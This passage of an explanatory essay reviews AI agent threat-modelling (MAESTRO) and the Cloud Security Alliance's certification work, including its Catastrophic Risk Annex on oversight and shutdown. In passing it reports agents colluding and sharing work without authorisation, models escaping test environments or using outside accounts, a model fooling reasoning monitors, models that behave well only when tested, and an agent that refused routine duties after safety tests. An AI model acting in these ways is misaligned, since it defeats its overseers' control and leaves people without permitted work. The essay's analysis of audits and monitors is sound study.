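Huang complained that the older methods often ignore agents whose goals drift away from what people intended. MAESTRO includes this problem, but nearly always as the result of an attack. In the ecosystem layer, attackers manipulate an agent's goals. The threats that cross layers include a misaligned goal that spreads from one agent to others, and Huang gives poisoned data as an example of a cause. His stock-trading agent that maximises losses has been corrupted. None of these examples describes the pharmacy assistant that learned in training to agree with its customers.

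He also criticised the older methods for neglecting agents that secretly cooperate and agents that compete and accidentally cause harm, but his own lists for the seven layers include neither problem. Secret cooperation mattered in the Hugging Face incident, where OpenAI found that agents with separate tasks had been sharing discoveries and dividing up work without authorisation. A team that relied on the lists could easily have overlooked that possibility.

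A few of the threats need no attacker, such as biased security agents and misleading descriptions of what an agent can do. Some of the defences Huang recommends would also help with misalignment, including mathematical checks that an agent's behaviour matches its goals and monitoring for unsafe actions while it runs. But when Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning, it found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the systems as simulated.

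In the OpenClaw analysis, Huang identified the lack of regular safety evaluations as a gap, but he rated it only medium and described the danger as security weaknesses going unnoticed. His entry on misused tools covers an attacker deleting files, but not an agent deleting them because it misunderstood its task.

Other frameworks have similar gaps. In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) scored 16 of them against 193 threats on a three-point scale. The frameworks scored lowest on non-determinism, meaning that an agent may behave differently each time it gets the same task. They averaged 1.231 in this area, where the researchers had expected at least 2.

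### Huang's other work and the evidence for MAESTRO

Huang co-wrote some of the published work that uses MAESTRO. *Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging A2A Protocol* (2025) applies it to Google's system for communication between agents. *AAGATE* (2025) describes a platform for governing agents and assigns its parts to MAESTRO's seven layers. Both papers say that traditional methods fall short for agents.

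His books include *Generative AI Security* (2024), which he edited for Springer, and others on Web3 for Wiley and Cambridge University Press. His consulting firm, DistributedApps.ai, published three more, two for AI engineers and one for chief AI officers. He was a core contributor to OWASP's list of the ten main risks in applications built on language models, and he has taken part in a NIST public working group on generative AI.

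MAESTRO is free to use, but Huang's firm sells training and advice that companies adopting it may want, so evidence from people who had no part in designing it counts for more. Other researchers have found it usable. *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (2025) adopted it because older approaches focused on attacks on the model and paid less attention to dangers from ordinary web content. *Securing Agentic AI* (2025) used it on an agent that monitors computer networks. *MCPThreatHive* called the seven layers a useful way to break down a system, but noted that MAESTRO works at the design stage and can't detect threats automatically.

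The best evidence came in August 2026, when Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues used MAESTRO in *Beyond the Mandate* to study a Google protocol that lets AI agents pay for purchases. They listed 48 threats, rated eight of them high, and built working demonstrations that covered all eight.

The demonstrations show that a team using MAESTRO can find attacks that work, at least on the test system the researchers built, but not that the same team would have missed those attacks with an older method. Aviv and colleagues had also studied the protocol closely, dividing each payment into five phases and comparing five ways of setting up the system, which may have helped them as much as MAESTRO did. A more direct test would be to give the same system to two equally skilled teams, one using each method, and count the real attacks each team failed to foresee.

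## Jim Reavis on guardrails, certification and catastrophic risk

Reavis has concentrated on how a company that has listed the threats to its AI agent can convince its customers that it has dealt with them. In an interview at the start of 2024, a few weeks after CSA launched the AI Safety Initiative, he said the initiative's job was to produce best practices, training and certifications so that organisations could show that they used AI responsibly and safely. CSA had already done this for cloud computing. Two years after the interview, it set out to do the same for risks to humanity as a whole.

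### What Reavis expected in 2024

Reavis wanted the initiative to build guardrails while people adopted AI, rather than stop AI in order to secure it first. He had heard Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argue on a podcast that the industry has to work this way because people keep finding new uses and new problems. Reavis thought that practice on existing systems would leave everyone better prepared to govern more powerful ones, which might arrive "a lot sooner than we think".

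This approach works for mistakes that a company can notice and repair. If the pharmacy's assistant gives bad advice about refunds, the company can correct it the next day, and other companies can learn from it. The approach works much less well for harm that nobody can undo. Altman also ran a company that would have lost a great deal from a halt, though that doesn't make his argument wrong.

Reavis expected little conflict over what the guardrails should be. He said governments would duplicate some of the industry's work, but the various groups were "about 80, 90% talking about the same thing". Like Sima's 95 percent, this was an estimate without data. Even if it was right, the remaining disagreement could be the important part. Nearly everyone thinks a company should encrypt its models and keep records, but people disagree strongly about whether a government should be able to block a model's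 release.

He also reported that frontier companies welcomed talks with regulators more than cloud providers had in their early days. He said they understood that the effects of AI could be "very existential" and didn't want to take all the responsibility. But a company that welcomes regulation in general may still oppose a particular law, as OpenAI did in August 2024 with a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. OpenAI argued that such rules should be federal.

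The interviewer pointed out that protecting a model is very different from stopping people from using it to discriminate, such as by denying mortgages to certain neighbourhoods. Reavis agreed, then talked mostly about how companies should manage the risks of the AI they build or buy. He also wanted AI systems to be able to explain their answers, partly so that people could catch this kind of discrimination.

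Reavis then forecast what would be in place in a year, chiefly a "fully baked" programme for certifying organisations. CSA missed that date. On 10 July 2025 it released the AICM, the catalogue on which certification would rest, but still called the certification programme, STAR for AI, "forthcoming" (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025). It opened STAR for AI to self-assessments on 23 October (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025). Level 2, which requires an outside certificate, followed on 20 November, about ten months late.

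Even then, it was what Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* called an initial version, meant to meet an immediate need while the industry learned more about AI's risks and formed a consensus on governing them. That is hard to reconcile with 80 or 90 percent agreement two years earlier. CSA updated the AICM in June 2026, and Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026) treated the accompanying material for assessors and auditors as no less important than the extra controls. By late 2026, companies could reach Level 2 by several routes, so the programme was probably close to what Reavis had described nearly three years earlier.

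He had also expected users of AI, not only providers, to need certificates. This has only partly happened. STAR for AI covers companies that embed AI in the services they offer, but a company that uses a chatbot only for its own paperwork isn't an obvious candidate.

His forecast about the models was better, though it was a fairly safe one to make in 2024. He expected several more powerful models within a year, with abilities nobody could predict. By early 2025, OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek had released models that work through a problem at length before answering.

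### A pledge, an automated review and an audit

In June 2025, months before certification was available, CSA launched two other ways for companies to show they were trustworthy. Reavis explained both that summer in Techstrong TV's *Jim Reavis CEO and Co-founder of Cloud Security Alliance*.

One was the AI Trustworthy Pledge. Companies that sign it promise to prioritise users' safety and obey the law, to be transparent about their AI systems, to develop and run those systems ethically, and to uphold the highest standards of privacy (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025). The ethical commitment includes fairness and being able to explain results. Reavis said more than 100 companies had signed in what he thought was less than a month.

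According to *The AI Trust Imperative* (Catteddu, 2025), companies signed by ticking a box, filling in a short form and sending their logo, and CSA gave them a digital badge.

Reavis joked that he had shamelessly stolen the idea from Jen Easterly, who introduced the Secure by Design pledge for software makers when she ran CISA. He thought it was worth recording that an organisation was committed to doing the right thing, even if nobody audited every detail. But CISA had asked its signatories to show measurable progress on seven goals within a year, such as getting more customers to use a second login step. CSA's signatories made broader promises with no deadline, so it would be hard to prove that any of them had broken one.

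Catteddu hoped each signature would put pressure on other companies until responsible practice became normal. That may happen, but a badge available to anyone who fills in a form doesn't help customers tell which companies are careful.

The other launch was Valid-AI-ted, pronounced "validated", which uses a large language model to grade security questionnaires. CSA began with cloud providers. A provider uploads its answers for STAR's lowest level, and the software compares them with CSA's guidance on implementing each control. The provider gets a private report with a score for every question and subject area. In Reavis's example, a company might learn that it had poorly explained how it manages encryption keys and get suggestions on what to do.

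A provider that passes gets a badge in the public registry, and one that fails can revise its answers and resubmit them. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) made the service free for members, with unlimited attempts, and charged non-members $595, with up to ten resubmissions. Google Cloud earned the first badge, which the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) announced in August.

Reavis (2025), in *Valid-AI-ted*, argued that software could review the registry's assessments faster and more consistently than people. He put the number of assessments at more than 4,000, but Security Boulevard's *Frameworks Don’t Build Trust. Adoption Does* (2026) gave 3,400 almost a year later, so the two figures probably measure different things. Reavis wanted buyers to be able to filter suppliers by score.

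CSA claimed the badge assured customers that the provider had assessed itself carefully and had achieved a robust level of security. The first claim is plausible, but the second doesn't follow, because software that reads only a company's answers can't verify them. A company with unlimited attempts can also learn which answers pass. When CSA extended the service to AI that November, it described the badge more modestly, as a sign that the self-assessment met CSA's benchmarks for completeness, clarity and mature governance (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025).

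Reavis placed the tool somewhere between a self-assessment and an experienced auditor. At launch, it was much closer to a self-assessment. That could change if CSA carries out his longer-term plan for the registry to draw evidence continuously from suppliers' logs and system settings, which are harder to embellish than a questionnaire.

Suppose the pharmacy chain wants to reassure customers about its assistant. If the chain signs the pledge, customers know it has made a public promise they can hold it to. If it earns the Valid-AI-ted badge, they also know it can describe sensible safeguards, such as a monthly review of the table of doses. An auditor could ask for the records of those reviews, interview the person responsible and compare the table with a current one. But even a good audit covers a sample of evidence from a limited period, so the auditor could confirm that the company tests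 its assistant without knowing whether the assistant will recommend a double dose next week.

In the first version of Level 2, outside auditors didn't necessarily check all the AI controls. A company needed a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. An outside body examined the company's management system for that certificate. The company also needed a self-assessment of its AICM controls that had passed Valid-AI-ted, software that checks what the company has written. Microsoft and Zendesk, a maker of customer-service software, were the first to qualify. The Cloud Security Alliance now says the ISO certificate shows that a company has a management system, and the AICM adds evidence that it has put further controls in place and had them assessed.

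None of this dealt with catastrophes. When the conversation with Techstrong TV turned to robots, Reavis said CSA had no solutions yet and would have to work out controls for catastrophic harm "when it gets kinetic", meaning when AI can exert physical force.

### The CSAI Foundation and the Catastrophic Risk Annex

CSA turned next to software agents. In March, Reavis (2026) explained in *Securing the Agentic Control Plane* why CSA had launched the CSAI Foundation. He wrote that guidance alone was no longer enough, and that CSA needed to help operate the systems that make trust possible. He used "agentic control plane" to mean the arrangements that give agents an identity, limit what they may do, and monitor whether they stay within those limits. He asked who is accountable for an agent, how to enforce its permissions and how to keep checking it, and admitted that there were no complete answers.

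These are mostly questions about security. In his example from *The hidden risk of AI autonomy* (Reavis, 2026), a purchasing agent approves a massive payment to an unfamiliar supplier because an attacker knew how to ask for it.

In his second *Securing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026), published in April, Reavis argued that two exponential trends, in the abilities of models and in the number of companies using agents, together made every failure more consequential, whether or not anyone had attacked the agent. He also announced a Catastrophic Risk Annex to the AICM, for risks that he called "a real threat to humanity in the future". This is his clearest statement that CSA should work on safety in the full sense. He ended by forecasting that security programmes would look radically different in a year. In 2024 he had made much the same forecast about the security industry, but over two years.

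According to the April article, CSA had also been trying to certify agents by putting them through scenarios and hostile tests, much as it certifies people. After repeated tests, one agent refused to post to a community platform where it had posted routinely for weeks. It said, unprompted, that the tests had pushed it into refusing its own duties. Reavis called this "safety overfitting" and warned that too much testing of this kind could produce agents that are safe only because they won't do anything.

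The warning is reasonable, but the evidence comes from one agent. The agent's explanation of its own behaviour also needs checking, since Anthropic came to regret relying on Claude's reports of its own beliefs. A simple experiment would run two copies of the agent, put only one through the tests, and compare how often each refuses.

CSA's documents give more detail on the Annex than Reavis does. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Catastrophic Risk Annex* (2026) defines catastrophic risks as large-scale, irreversible and society-wide, and gives the loss of human oversight as an example. It also acknowledges that many existing controls are too abstract to check, too static to capture what a system does while running, or too narrow. The project is CSA's most concrete step towards the safety work that Huang said would follow security.

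CSA planned four phases. From June to September 2026, experts would turn catastrophic scenarios into controls on things such as an agent's autonomy, tool use and containment. By the end of December, they would write tests for those controls. Pilot audits at AI labs, other companies and cloud providers would run through the first half of 2027, and CSA would publish registry entries and a report by the end of that year. The plan covers AI in critical infrastructure but doesn't mention robots, so it may leave Reavis's question about physical AI open.

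According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Catastrophic Risk Annex*, the project began in June and is due to finish in December 2027. Catteddu leads it with John Yeoh, CSA's chief scientific officer. Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker formerly known as Open Philanthropy, funds it. In August, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) said that experts in AI safety, cybersecurity and national security would write the controls and look for weaknesses in them. It still described the controls as something to be developed, about eight weeks before the end of the phase meant to produce them.

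### Can an auditor check for loss of oversight?

CSA breaks "loss of human oversight", which sounds too vague to audit, into smaller claims that an auditor could test. The auditor could try to get an agent to act without the required human approval, or order a shutdown in the middle of a task and see whether the agent stops. The auditor could also check whether the company can reverse what the agent has already done. If a company claimed it could stop every copy of an agent within five minutes, for example, the auditor could time the shutdown.

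The incidents of summer 2026 support this approach. An auditor who tried to open an outside website from inside the environment used to test Anthropic's models would have found the mistaken internet connection immediately.

In *Downwind of the Labs*, CSA chief analyst Mogull (2026) compared these incidents to industrial accidents. He pointed out that Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI and had never accepted the risk of its tests, like a town downwind of a chemical plant. He added that Meta had disclosed a similar escape. He advised isolating agents on the assumption that they are hostile, monitoring them without relying on their own logs, and keeping a shutdown switch that doesn't depend on their cooperation. An auditor could check all three. Chemical plants and airlines have long worked under safety rules that inspectors enforce, although those industries learned many of their rules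 from accidents that everyone else survived.

But such an audit would miss some failures. GPT-5.6 Sol did not bypass any barrier when it used outside accounts without authorisation, and Anthropic's new monitors would not have detected the Mythos 5 incident. A company could have working barriers and monitors, with records to prove it, and still lose control for a while.

A capable model might also suspect it was being tested and behave well until the audit ended. The auditor's evidence would then be accurate for the audit but misleading about normal use.

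It is also hard to know how much protection a control gives. Insurers can estimate the risk of fire from thousands of past fires, but nobody has records of AI catastrophes. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, sets out open questions about how to measure such risks rigorously. According to Reavis, CSA will use the Delphi method, in which experts score something separately, see a summary of the group's scores and then reconsider their own. This can show where experts agree, but their shared view may still be wrong.

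The Annex will therefore probably be most useful for containment and shutdown. An auditor can verify that a company can stop an agent once the company notices a problem. Verifying that the company will notice is much harder, and no auditor can yet verify that a model won't try to escape. If CSA sells a certificate for catastrophic risk, customers may well assume it covers all three.

### Who pays for the standards

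AI and security companies help fund the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), which writes standards for them. CSA's *CSAI Foundation* lists three security vendors, Rubrik, Qualys and Zscaler, as "Vanguard members", and CSA's announcement of the foundation included praise from Cloudflare, another vendor. CSA also charges fees for STAR Level 2, which it says are discounted for corporate members.

Influence over the content is a greater concern than the fees. Qualys, which sells tools for managing software flaws, collaborated on the foundation's report about how companies should manage such flaws. In August 2025, Reavis appeared on the security vendor Illumio's podcast and began by thanking the company for sponsoring CSA. In that conversation, *Live from Black Hat 2025* (2025), he also said that CSA's solutions come from its community and not from the top down.

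Anyone can volunteer for CSA, its research is free, and it put the report it wrote with Qualys out for open peer review. CSA calls the foundation independent, and Reavis says companies need a vendor-neutral framework that no company could build alone. Open review should make it hard for one vendor to get its own product written into a standard. Vendors' interests also partly conflict, since companies that sell security gain from strict controls, while companies that build AI would prefer easy ones.

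Openness helps less against interests that most participants share. Volunteers from AI companies and their suppliers could all sincerely prefer controls that let development continue at its current pace. Customers may also have less time to volunteer than companies whose products are at stake.

In May 2026, Security Boulevard pointed out that Anthropic, Microsoft and other large companies had joined the STAR for AI registry, but the specialist vendors that sell security for AI agents had not. It argued that these vendors should submit to the standards they help customers meet.

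The Annex is better protected from vendor influence than most of CSA's work because Coefficient Giving doesn't sell AI or security products. But CSA names its AI Resilience Center of Excellence as a stakeholder in the project, and SecurityInfoWatch's *Cloud Security Alliance Launches AI Resilience Center Of Excellence* (2026) identifies Rubrik as the centre's lead founding partner. Members of the foundation's Executive Advisory Committee can also join the group that writes the controls.

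Participation in the pilot audits will be voluntary, so a lab that expects to fail can decline. CSA already keeps the detailed Valid-AI-ted reports private, so customers see the badges but not the failed attempts. If it does the same with the pilot audits, outsiders will find it hard to judge how demanding the controls were or how well the companies met them.
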